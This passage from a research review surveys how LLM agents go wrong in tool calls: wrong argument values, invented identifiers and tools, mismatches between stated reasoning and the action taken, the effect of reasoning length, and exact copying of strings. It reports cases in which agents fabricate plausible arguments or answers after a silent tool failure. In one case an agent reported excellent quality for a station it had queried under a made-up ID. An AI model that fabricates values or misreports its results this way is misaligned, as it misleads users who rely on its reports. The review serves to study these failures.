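The rate seems to have fallen since 2024. When the team ran SWE-agent with StateMirror on 385 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 46 of 3,829 checked calls (1.2%) were based on a false assumption and then failed. Of 475 runs by Qwen3.8-27B, 79 (17%) had at least one flagged call, compared with 44% of the runs in the 2024 data. These newer figures are too low, because in tests StateMirror missed 28% of such calls in failed runs and 47% in successful ones. But even if the 1.2% rate were doubled, it would be well below 8%. The tasks also differ, so better models may not explain all of the fall.

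*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) has a higher figure, from agents that build financial models in spreadsheets. Of their 23,186 calls, at least 2,009 (8.7%) returned an error. This is close to the 7.9% from the older coding agents, but it measures something broader, since it includes every kind of error message:

- 1,350 were exceptions or syntax errors in Python code that the agents had written.
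- 467 were calls with no file path or no command in them, apparently because a limit on output length had cut off the arguments.
- 163 were operations that the sandbox refused.
- 29 had other causes, including eight calls to tools that do not exist.

Agents still delivered a workbook in 539 of the 547 runs with a visible Python failure, though those workbooks may have been wrong. Many of the mistakes involved misusing the spreadsheet library openpyxl, such as using a `Font` object from a module that doesn't have one. The agents nearly always corrected the faulty line rather than deleting the formatting.

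Wrong paths are still a leading cause of failed calls to tools that work on files. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, missing paths or resources caused 59.5% of failures in file tools and 27.3% in shell tools. Most shell failures came from errors in the command or script itself.

Schema errors are harder to interpret, because they may not be the model's fault. In *AgentLens* (2026), 20 of 21 reviews of Kimi K2.6 reported malformed arguments, but the cause was a bug in a service that passed the model's calls to the harness.

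None of these counts covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the error rate of current leading agents could be quite different.

### The right tool with the wrong value

Benchmarks can measure errors that produce no message, because they have an answer key. Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ToolScan*, an early benchmark from Salesforce, sorted tool-use errors into seven types:

- too few calls;
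- repeated calls;
- invented function names;
- badly formatted output;
- wrong argument names;
- wrong argument types;
- wrong argument values.

Software can check argument names and types against the schema, but it often cannot check whether a value is correct. A model that has learned the schema well will therefore mostly make errors in values, which are the hardest to catch, and later benchmarks show this pattern.

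In *Advancing and Benchmarking Personalized Tool Invocation for LLMs*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,083 requests, such as an order for a hamburger. The requests left out details, like the delivery address, that the model had to take from the user's profile. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the general models they tested, named the right tool in 92% of cases but got every argument value right in only 35%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 83% and 29%. All of these models are now old.

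The gap between 92% and 35% exaggerates how much harder values are than tool names, because a request needs several values and one mistake makes the whole request count as wrong. GPT-4-turbo got 81% of individual values right when they were in the request, and 68% when they were in the profile. At 81% per value, a model would get five independent values all right only about 35% of the time ($0.81^5 \approx 0.35$).

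*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) reports a similar gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, wrote test scenarios from tool descriptions, including the calls an agent should make. A second model graded 391 of these scenarios and judged the choice of tools perfect in 77% and the arguments perfect in 42%. Arguments usually lost marks because a value was inaccurate. Only 3 of 893 calls used an invented tool name.

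The model was writing scenarios, not carrying out tasks, so it had no tool results or error messages to work from, and the figures don't measure an agent's error rate. Across 222 tools, those with more arguments tended to score lower, although the correlation was weak (−0.29). The tools for Git, which manages versions of code, had an average of 11.2 arguments each, nearly all optional. One of them, `ref`, appears in seven of the tools with different meanings, so a value can be valid and still mean the wrong thing. For example, `ref` sets the starting point in the tool that lists past changes, but it names the version to compare against in the tool that compares versions.

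### When a wrong value is really a planning error

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) traces wrong values further back with a puzzle-like benchmark. It generates new functions for each test, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The functions have meaningless names, and they take and return three-digit numbers. The model has to compute a target number by working out which functions feed into which. A call with a wrong input returns a random number without any warning.

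GPT-5 solved 72.5% of puzzles that needed five calls and 15.0% of those that needed twenty. None of its 6,054 errors was an invented function name or a wrong number of inputs. In 20.4% of them, it gave a wrong value for a quantity it had already obtained. In the other 79.6%, it gave a value for a quantity it had not yet obtained, because it had skipped or postponed the call that would have produced it. The pattern was similar for all seven models, with values "not yet known" accounting for at least two thirds of each model's errors.

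Maekawa and colleagues classify these premature values as errors in the sequence of calls. A study that looked only at the calls would classify them as wrong arguments. Both descriptions are accurate, but the model has to make another call first to fix the mistake, and writing the number more carefully wouldn't help.

Part of the problem was keeping track of known values. When the researchers changed the functions so that each result also listed all the values obtained so far, GPT-5's success rate on a set of five-call puzzles rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, even though the list only repeated information already in the context. Most of the other models also improved, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse.

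The same study shows why a model's total number of errors is a poor measure of how well it performs. Gemini 2.5 Flash made only 235 errors, far fewer than GPT-5, because it usually stopped after about one call on puzzles it failed. It solved 31.5% of the five-call puzzles, less than half GPT-5's share.

More recent models show the same tendency in more realistic tasks. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on requests from simulated users in areas such as healthcare, finance and travel. A language model then sorted the failed runs of four representative models by cause. Calls in the wrong order were the most common cause for all four, and a typical case was changing a record without looking it up first. Wrong values were mainly a problem for small models, which put the user's own words into fields meant for IDs or invented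 placeholder IDs. Since a language model assigned these causes, they are less certain than the errors in the number puzzles, which software could check exactly.

### Fabricated arguments

*Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), describes an experiment in which tools required arguments that the user hadn't mentioned. The models could have asked the user for the missing values, but they tended to invent plausible ones.

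Newer models still fail more often when users leave out details. In tests by Yang and colleagues, five leading commercial models completed an average of 42.9% of tasks when the simulated user was clear, but only 23.5% when the user left out details that the model could have worked out from the context. None of the other difficult behaviours they tested, such as contradictory demands or hostility, lowered the score as much. Some of these failures involved invented values, but the models also often stopped too early or waited for the user to explain.

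A fabricated argument is different from fabricated tool use, where the model reports the result of a call that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 runs in which commercial models gave a wrong answer and no tool call ran. In 462 of them, the model wrote both an action and a final answer in a single response, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before carrying out the action. The harness partly caused these failures, and no argument was at fault.

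*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of fabricated identifiers. Chethan, who works at Siemens, built simulated operations for six industries, along with 12 tools for analysing their data. The model, Qwen3-32B, answered 72 ordinary questions, such as "What are the top failure modes at the bonding station?" To answer this one, it had to give a tool the station's identifier, `S4`, but the schema accepted any string and did not list the valid identifiers.

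The model made up an identifier in 31 of the 72 cases (43%). The names were sensible but did not exist, such as `BOND-1` for the bonding station and `TABLET-PRESS-1` for a machine in a drug factory. The rate was between 33% and 50% in each of the six industries. When the schema listed the valid identifiers, the model made up none.

During the development of this system, the agent searched for quality problems at `BOND-1`, and the database returned no rows because no such station existed. The agent interpreted the empty result as a lack of problems and reported that the bonding station's quality was excellent. The bonding station actually had the highest rate of reported defects on the line that week.

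It isn't clear how often this happened in the experiment. According to the paper's text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers returned empty results, which the agent took to mean that there were no data or no problems. The other four caused database errors. But the paper's results table lists 27 empty results separately from the 31 invented identifiers.

The 43% also shouldn't be taken as a general rate for agents, because the model apparently had no way to find out the real identifiers and had to either guess or admit that it didn't know. Agents that can look up identifiers should invent them less often. For example, a coding agent can usually list a folder before it opens a file, and an agent with a search tool can look up a customer's number.

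### Wrong values that the environment accepts

Commercial software can also hide a wrong value, as Chethan's database did. In an example from *SilentProbe* (2026), a paid service for finding people by job and company returned zero results and no error for the job level `vice_president`, because the service uses a different term. Its schema declares the field only as a string, so it didn't rule out that value.

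But the same service appears to have ignored a badly written range for company size, since two searches with different mistakes in the range returned the same 160,884 records. Most of these were for companies outside the requested size range. This is probably worse than an empty result, which might make someone suspicious.

*RITE* (2026), a test for shopping agents, covers a wider range of silent errors. It inserts one wrong but valid value at a time into a tool's input or output, such as a nearly identical product, a changed detail in a customer's profile, a number in the wrong range or outdated information. Because the errors are planted, the test can measure how well a system copes with them but not how often they occur.

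Agents seem to be poor at noticing such problems. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) studied how agents respond to malfunctioning tools. When a tool returned only part of the data without reporting a problem, agents almost never repeated the call. Even DeepSeek, which fabricated least overall, did so in 27.2% of its runs with this kind of fault. Agents that did retry a failing call mostly ended up giving honest answers. The faults were in the tools rather than the arguments, but a search with the wrong filter returns the same kind of plausible, incomplete result.

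### Why wrong calls can be common but rarely decisive

The high number of faulty calls is compatible with the finding that most decisive errors are in the reasoning, because a failed run can contain several errors. In Shan and colleagues' data, the average failed run had between two and three confirmed errors, whereas the annotators of TrajErrBench chose only one decisive error per run.

The errors counted here are also easier to repair than a false belief, because they produce an error message. Agents got the command to work in about 70% of the episodes that Shan and colleagues traced.

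Both kinds of study can also miss wrong arguments that the environment accepts. An edit to the shop's old payment file would not count as a failed call, and annotators would label it a reasoning error if it came from a false belief.

The 7.9% therefore includes only visible faults, and the total share of wrong arguments could be considerably higher. Measuring that total would require knowing the correct value of every argument in every call. Researchers have those values for the number puzzles but rarely for real tasks, because there is often more than one reasonable next call.

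## Does the tool call do what the reasoning said, and does more reasoning help?

An agent's tool call usually does what its reasoning said. In two studies that compared an agent's written decision with its next action, the decision and action disagreed in roughly 1% to 4% of steps. They disagree more often when the model has to convert its words into another form, such as a point on a screen, or when it acts without first writing down a decision. A little reasoning helps models pick the right tool, but in the one experiment that separates tool choice from arguments, it had almost no effect on the arguments. Reasoning can also lead models to call tools that are unavailable or unnecessary.

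Comparing a call with the text before it has one advantage over counting wrong arguments, which is that nobody has to know the correct value. It helps to divide the path to an action into two links:

$$\text{reasoning} \;\rightarrow\; \text{stated conclusion} \;\rightarrow\; \text{executed action}$$

In the online shop example, an agent that knows which folder the program loads but decides to edit the old copy goes wrong at the first link, from belief to conclusion. An agent that decides to edit `src/payments/client.py` but writes `src/payment/client.py` in the call goes wrong at the second, from conclusion to call. A false belief about the folders breaks neither link, because the agent still draws the conclusion that follows from that belief and makes the matching call.

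### Testing both links with poker

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured the two links separately by having language models play Texas Hold'em against each other. Poker suits this because a program can estimate each hand's strength and use a simple rule to work out a reference action.

The rule uses two numbers. Equity is the player's chance of winning, which the program estimates from 500 simulated deals. Pot odds are the cost of staying in, as a share of the pot after the player has paid. If calling costs $c$ chips and the pot holds $p$, then

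$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{c}{p + c}$$

The player should fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise.

The main games compared several prompts, including one that called for step-by-step reasoning followed by a line stating the decision. In a separate diagnostic run, the model was told to write four labelled lines before giving its action as JSON: its equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Software can then check the first link by working out whether the decision follows from the model's own numbers, and the second by comparing the decision line with the JSON.

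The models' tool calls almost always matched what their reasoning had said. But the measured rate of mismatches depended heavily on how the software found the stated conclusion. One method read it from the labelled decision line, and the other took the last phrase like "should raise" in the free text.

| Model | Mismatches, phrase search | Mismatches, decision line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
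| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few readable answers | 1.4% |

The phrase search did badly because reasoning text mentions options that the model rejects. For example, if a model writes that raising is best although it could also call, the search may pick out "call". Most of the apparent 22% to 26% mismatch between reasoning and action was therefore measurement error. Anyone who infers an agent's intention from its reasoning text could make the same mistake.

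Poker is an easy test of the second link, though, because the model only has to repeat one of four words (fold, check, call or raise) that it has just written. A file path, by comparison, can run to dozens of characters. The JSON also has a field for the number of chips to bet, the closest thing in the game to an action argument, but the decision line contains no amount to compare it with. So the experiment shows that models carry out the kind of action they have announced, but not how well they copy exact values.

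### Where the poker decisions went wrong

The first link was much weaker. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 decisions (38%). Wang could classify 653 of these errors, along with 466 errors by DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

| Cause of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Bad input (stated equity off by more than 0.15) | 37.8% | 51.5% |
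| Misapplied rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

A misapplied rule means that the model's numbers were plausible and it stated the rule correctly, but its decision did not follow. In one example, Haiku gave these values:

| Line | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Equity | 0.42 |
| Pot odds | 0.167 |
| Rule | The rule above, stated correctly |
| Decision | Call |

The rule required a raise because 0.42 is far above the threshold of $0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217$. Haiku wrote that the hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents and that it would call, which it then did.

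In all but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications, as in this one, the model chose a more cautious action than its rule required. Mistakes in comparing two numbers would presumably go both ways. The stated equity was also on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so these weren't close cases. Under a new prompt with instructions to apply the rule mechanically and ignore how weak a hand looked, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

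The word "error" is a little harsh here, because the prompt's rule is crude poker. It requires a raise with any hand clearly worth more than the price of calling, but a good player might well call with a 42% chance against several opponents. Haiku may have been following ordinary poker sense. Even so, a reader who checked each line of its reasoning for false statements would have found none, because the fault was in the step from the numbers to the decision.

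Haiku misapplied rules in 11.3% of its decisions and had mismatches at the second link in 0.7%. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, the figures were 3.1% and 1.4%, but its figures are less certain because only 62% of its responses included the labelled lines. DeepSeek's main problem came earlier, in estimating how good its hand was. These results agree with the annotated failures described earlier, in which most decisive errors were in the reasoning. They also suggest that the weak point in the reasoning varies by model.

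### Mismatches in software agents

Coding agents take more complicated actions than poker players, but their actions still mostly match their stated thoughts. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled each step in 120 runs by three software agents according to whether the action followed from the thought before it.

| Agent | Mismatches in successful runs | Mismatches in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% |
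| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% | 4.8% |

Mismatches were more common in failed runs for all three agents. One of RepairAgent's 10 successful runs contained a mismatch, compared with 12 of its 30 failed runs. Part of that difference comes from length, since its failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful ones 22, but a single mismatch could also waste many steps. In one run, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty one. The correct patch was available at step 6, yet the agent kept working until step 38 because of the confusion.

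These agents used older models, including GPT-3.5 in RepairAgent. The labels are also too coarse to show how often agents get an exact value wrong. An annotator who asks whether opening a file makes sense after the thought "I should look at the payment client" could easily miss that the path lacks an "s". The 1% to 5% in the table is better read as how often agents did something different from what they had planned.

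### Turning words into screen positions

The mismatch rate seems to be much higher when an agent works by looking at a screen. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B, a small model that operates phone apps from screenshots. For each step, they gave the model's reasoning text to three larger models and had each one choose an action 32 times. The step counted as a mismatch if the majority choice differed from GUI-Owl-7B's action.

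| | Correct action | Wrong action | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the reasoning | 5,531 | 1,976 | 73.7% |
| Action did not match | 456 | 2,037 | 18.3% |

By this measure, a quarter of the actions did not match the reasoning, and those actions were usually wrong. The size of both effects is uncertain for two reasons. First, the method was right about 90% of the time on a test set labelled by people, but half of that set was mismatches. In ordinary runs, where mismatches are less common, false alarms could make up a larger share of the steps it flags. Second, the judges may be better at using phones than the model they are judging. If GUI-Owl-7B reasons badly and then taps the wrong button, a larger model that reads the same reasoning might ignore it and choose the right button. The step would count as a mismatch even though the action followed from the reasoning, which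 would make mismatches look more harmful than they are.

Even if every label is correct, 1,976 of the 4,013 wrong actions (49%) matched the reasoning, so checking for mismatches would miss about half of this model's errors.

Qu and colleagues also sorted 108 of the mismatches by type. In 61.1%, the model chose a different kind of action from the one in its reasoning. In 37.0%, it chose the right kind but the wrong target, which is the closest equivalent to a wrong argument in a tool call. The remaining two had no valid effect.

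The high share of wrong targets makes sense because the second link requires an extra step on a phone. The reasoning text might mention a search button, but the action must give the button's screen coordinates, which the model has to work out from the image. A coding agent that has written the correct path in its reasoning only needs to copy it.

Another experiment by the same team shows that the reasoning text still strongly guides the action. The researchers kept the text fixed and had the model choose an action from it many times. For most steps, nearly all of the choices were the same, so most of the variation in the model's actions came from variation in its reasoning text.

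### When the model never writes down its decision

Some researchers describe a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model seems to register that it needs a tool but doesn't call it. The model in these experiments doesn't write down a conclusion before acting. That is the main difference from the poker results, which the gap seems to contradict directly.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. To find out which questions each model could handle alone, they had it answer 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions ten times each without tools. They counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model got at least one of the ten answers wrong. Then they offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model used it.

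The models made the wrong choice about whether to use a tool in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily in 38% of the arithmetic problems and failed to use it when needed in only 3.5%, whereas Llama-3.2-3B failed to use it when needed in 39%.

To test whether the models' internal activations contained information about when a tool was needed, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations. It predicted whether a question required a tool from the activations just before the model began to respond. The probe was right in most cases where the model made the wrong choice. The team then used software to force or block tool calls on new questions based on the probe's predictions. Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong choices fell from 41.6% to 9.4% in arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual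 questions.

This shows that the model contained useful information about whether it needed a tool, but that this information did not determine what it did. It is weaker evidence that the model concluded something and failed to act on it. The researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, which gave it an advantage over the model. The probe may have detected something as simple as the length of a sum, which the activations would contain whether or not the model had judged its own ability. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their evidence is only correlational.

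They also tried a version much closer to the poker experiment, in which the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it needed a tool before dealing with the question.

| Model | Action contradicted the answer, arithmetic | Action contradicted the answer, factual |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.1% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.9% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.6% | 9.7% |

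When the models stated in their text whether they needed a tool, most usually acted on that answer, though Qwen3-4B often didn't on factual questions. But the answers were poor. In arithmetic, their agreement with the actual need for a tool was between 0.07 and 0.23, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Llama-3.1-8B answered that it didn't need a tool for any factual question and never searched, so it scored perfectly on consistency but got no help with the questions it couldn't answer.

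Writing the conclusion down therefore mainly strengthens the second link. Asking for a "yes" or "no" also changed whether the models used the calculator in 18% to 49% of the arithmetic problems. An agent that has to state its decision before each call may be easier to check, but it won't necessarily make the calls it would have made otherwise.

### How much reasoning helps with one call

If the first link is the weak one, longer reasoning might help. *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) tested this on 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. Each request came with two to four tools, and the model had to choose one and fill in its arguments. Qi cut off the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens, then had the model write the call.

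The most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model from 2024. The last column, calculated from Qi's figures, shows how often the arguments were wrong when the model chose the right tool.

| Reasoning tokens | Correct call | Wrong or invented tool | Right tool, wrong arguments | Argument errors given the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 33.5% | 19.5% | 31% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 4.0% | 32.0% | 33% |
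| 64 | 58.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% | 40% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 19.0% | 29.0% | 36% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 46.0% | 27.5% | 52% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 52.5% | 23.5% | 51% |

Thirty-two tokens of reasoning, or about two dozen words, nearly eliminated errors in choosing the tool. For example, the model might write that Heron's formula gives the area of a triangle from its three sides, and then call the function for Heron's formula. But the rate of argument errors stayed about the same, at 31% without reasoning and 33% with it. Brief reasoning may have helped the arguments slightly, because the model was now also choosing the right tool for some harder requests, which could have hidden an improvement. Still, nearly all of the improvement came from the choice of tool, and almost all of the remaining errors were in the arguments.

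With 256 tokens of reasoning, the model did worse than with none. Two other small models also did best with 32 tokens out of these six budgets. Qwen2.5-7B went from 40.5% without reasoning to 82.5% with 32 tokens, then fell to 18.0% with 256. Phi-3-mini went from 29.5% to 86.0% and then to 66.5%, so it still did better with 256 tokens than without reasoning.

Qi attributes the collapse to longer reasoning misdirecting the model. Alternatively, the two Qwen models may have finished reasoning and kept writing because nothing stopped them. They used every token of every budget, whereas Phi-3-mini stopped early in 68% of cases when the limit was 256 tokens. Some of the calls also suggest that a small model had drifted on to another task. After 256 tokens on a weather request, for example, the 1.5B model called `photosynthesis.process`, a nonexistent tool unrelated to the weather. The collapse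 may therefore be weak evidence about newer models that have learned in training when to stop reasoning, none of which Qi tested.

The benefit of brief reasoning is easier to believe, and it may come mostly from naming the tool early. Qi tried a template that had the model first write the function's name and main arguments in at most 30 tokens. Accuracy was about the same as with 32 tokens of free reasoning, and the final calls contained no invented tools. Like the decision line in poker, the template states the conclusion just before the call.

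Results from larger or more recent models are mixed. In the poker games, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement with the reference rule from 53.1% to 61.0%, but changed the other two models' agreement by at most one percentage point. In phone tasks, Qu and colleagues found that switching reasoning off usually made actions more accurate. GUI-Owl-7B's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 67.7% on their dataset of Chinese apps, and MiMo-VL-7B-SFT's rose from 56.6% to 70.3% on another test.

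They looked more closely at a few models and found that reasoning made the choice of action more varied. It helped on steps where the model was unreliable but did harm on steps that the model had nearly always got right. With eight tries at each step, the model was more likely to get at least one right if it reasoned. Their test also puts reasoning at some disadvantage because it compares each action with one recorded by a person. If reasoning leads the model to a different route that would also have worked, that counts as an error.

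### Reasoning and calls to missing tools

Training a model to reason can also make it worse at recognising when it can't do something. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that required one of 296 tools and then withheld that tool. In one version, the model had no tools, and the user asked for the missing one by name. In the other, it had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both was to admit that it couldn't help. A language model judged how often the answers used a made-up tool or misused the irrelevant one.

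The most informative experiment used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B to use tools. One copy learned to reason before calling a tool, and the other learned to call tools directly.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Invented or misused, no tools | Invented or misused, irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
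| Trained to call directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The two copies had the same data, rewards and settings, so reasoning made a difference. But the copy that reasoned also learned far more from its training, as the last column shows. It may have invented tools more often simply because it had moved further towards always calling one. Comparing copies with equal scores on ordinary tasks would help separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning more in training.

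Training on ordinary mathematics problems without tools also raised the rate of invented calls, which is evidence against the idea that the model had simply practised calling tools too much.

The effect is less clear in models whose reasoning can be turned on or off. When only an irrelevant tool was available, turning on reasoning raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B wrongly called a tool from 36.2% to 56.8%. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 46.6% to 50.7%, a difference of about 12 questions out of 296, which could be chance. When no tools were available, both models invented one only 4% to 9% of the time, with or without reasoning.

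These situations are also unusual. In earlier counts, models hardly ever invented a tool when they had a suitable one, and a harness would normally reject a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The greater danger is that the model also makes up the tool's result and uses it to answer the user. The test counts these cases too.

The effect was hard to undo. An instruction to use only the tools provided lowered the rate with no tools from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented answers lowered it to 55.8%, but the score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

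### Why thinking can both narrow and widen the gap

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) seems to take a more favourable view of reasoning. The team gave 18 models 1,076 tasks; some required tools, some required none and some were a mixture. In one test, the model only had to name the tools it would need. In another, it carried out the task and could call any tool. Comparing the two tests showed how often a model named the right tools but called the wrong ones or none.

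When every task required tools, the gap between naming the right tools and calling them was smaller with reasoning. Qwen3-235B named the right tools but failed to call them in 43.9% of these tasks without reasoning and 4.3% with it. This rate fell from 10.3% to 6.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 8.4% to 6.8% for Qwen3.5-397B.

Where no tools were necessary, such as in translation, the gap grew or stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly said that it needed no tools but called one anyway in 23.1% of these tasks without reasoning and 42.0% with it. For Qwen3-235B, the share rose from 1.8% to 19.9%, and for Qwen3.5-397B it hardly changed. Part of the increase came from better answers in the first test, because a model that more often says it needs no tool has more chances to contradict itself. The actions themselves give a clearer picture:

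| Model | Right tools called when needed, without → with reasoning | No tools called when none needed, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% → 96.2% | 23.0% → 14.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.3% → 97.2% | 45.5% → 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94.5% → 95.9% | 21.9% → 22.4% |

(The first pair of figures is the average overlap between the tools that the model called and those that the task required.)

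For Claude and Qwen3-235B, reasoning was associated with more tool use of both kinds. This would also explain much of the disagreement with Yin and colleagues. If reasoning makes a model more likely to call a tool, reasoning will look helpful in a test where every task needs one and harmful in a test where the right response is not to call one. However, the comparison has only three pairs of models, and Qwen3.5-397B shows little effect either way.

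The mixed tasks required a separate decision about each part, and no model both named and called exactly the right tools in more than 14% of them. GPT-5.5, which reasons before it answers, named exactly the right tools but called a different set in 57.3% of these tasks, a much higher mismatch rate than any in the poker games. Here again, the model had named the tools in a separate test, so the list was not in the conversation when it made its calls.

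Unnecessary calls waste time and money but often don't make the answer worse. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called at least one tool in about 86% of the tasks that needed none, and it still completed 96% of them correctly.

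## Why do models get paths, IDs and keys wrong when the right string is in front of them?

A language model repeats a path from its context by predicting it token by token, like any other text, because it has no copy command. A similar token can therefore replace the right one at any point. How often that happens depends heavily on the model. In a benchmark from October 2026, three small models got between a third and more than half of long random keys wrong, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model in the test, got fewer than 1% wrong. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse when it also had to work out which passage to copy and where to stop. There is little direct evidence that tokenization causes wrong paths, although it is a popular explanation for miscopied strings.

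### How a model copies

To copy a string, a model has to find it in the context, follow it, and stop at its end. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how models often follow a string using parts of the network called induction heads. These look for an earlier occurrence of the tokens the model has just written and retrieve the token that came next. If the model has written `TIMEOUT =` and the context contains `TIMEOUT = 30`, the induction heads retrieve `30`.

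This works well when the last few tokens occur in only one place. But in the online shop's repository, `src/` is followed by `payment` in some places and `payments` in others. Matching the preceding text isn't enough to choose between them, so the choice depends on whatever else the model has represented about the task. If it picks `payment`, it may then copy the rest of the old path exactly. The result looks like a dropped letter, but the model may have copied the wrong path.

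At the first token, the model has no copied text to match yet, so it has to use the meaning of the request to find where the string starts.

### A benchmark of exact copying

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, tested exact copying with four tasks:

- extracting clauses from company contracts into a JSON-style object;
- quoting a passage from a scientific article;
- explaining a piece of Python code and then reproducing it;
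- reproducing a made-up private key in the format used by OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly, apart from blank lines, outer whitespace and a few harmless differences in code layout.

| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7% | 68.3% | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 77.2% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
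| Ministral-8B | 19.2% | 41.4% | 96.1% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.3% | 80.0% | 65.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.8% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0% | 77.2% | 97.4% | 99.2% |

Random keys test copying most directly, because they have no meaning to help the model guess the next character. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 248 of the 250 keys right but only 79 of the 141 contract answers. A model that can copy a long random key should also be able to copy an English clause, so most of its contract errors probably came from choosing the wrong text, cutting it off in the wrong place or formatting it incorrectly.

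Results from fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, support this. With 658 contract examples, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 5.7% to 90.1%, and the other two small models reached more than 96%, so before fine-tuning they had probably not understood exactly what the task required. On random keys, 2,250 examples raised Qwen3-4B's score only from 53.6% to 56.0%, which looks more like a limit on its ability to copy. Ministral-8B's score on the same task rose from 42.8% to 98.0%, so not all small models have that limit.

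In the contract task, as in tool calls, the model also has to escape quotation marks and line breaks inside a JSON string, so the correct output differs from the source. Zhang and colleagues tried a decoder that allowed only tokens that continued the source text, and it scored zero on contracts with all three small models.

The benchmark has no short paths or record IDs, so its error rates don't apply to typical action arguments. Its long passages are closer to the old text an agent has to reproduce when it edits a file.

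### Drift, overrun and the source margin

Zhang and colleagues describe two main types of error. In a drift, the model writes a wrong token in the middle of the string. In an overrun, it copies correctly but continues past the end. (Models also sometimes stop too early. In one example, a model quoted the first sentence of a laboratory procedure and took the full stop as the end.)

To see how close a model comes to such errors, they measure the source margin. Let $o[v]$ be the logit, or score, that the model gives to a candidate token $v$, and let $x_j$ be the next token in the source. The margin is

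$$\Delta = o[x_j] - \max_{v \neq x_j} o[v]$$

A positive margin means that the model scores the source token above every alternative. If the software always picks the top-scoring token, as in this benchmark, any positive margin is enough to copy the token correctly. If it samples from the probabilities, it can still pick a wrong token when the margin is small. At a margin of 0.5, for example, the next most likely token is about 61% as likely as the correct one ($e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$).

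Most tokens that Qwen3-8B copied correctly scored far above their closest rivals, while at errors the two scores were usually close. In a drift, the correct token usually scored slightly below its rival. In an overrun, where the model kept copying when it should have stopped, the next source token scored slightly above the alternative.

In one example, a key contained the letters `IPv`, and the model wrote `Ipv`, with a lowercase `p`. It copied everything around them correctly, and the margin was only just below zero, but one wrong letter makes a key useless. The model probably wasn't correcting the string towards a more familiar word, because `IPv` begins the common terms IPv4 and IPv6.

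### How CopyGen keeps a copy on track

Zhang and colleagues also built CopyGen, an add-on that controls copying while a model writes. It leaves the model unchanged and uses three small trained networks to make the following decisions.

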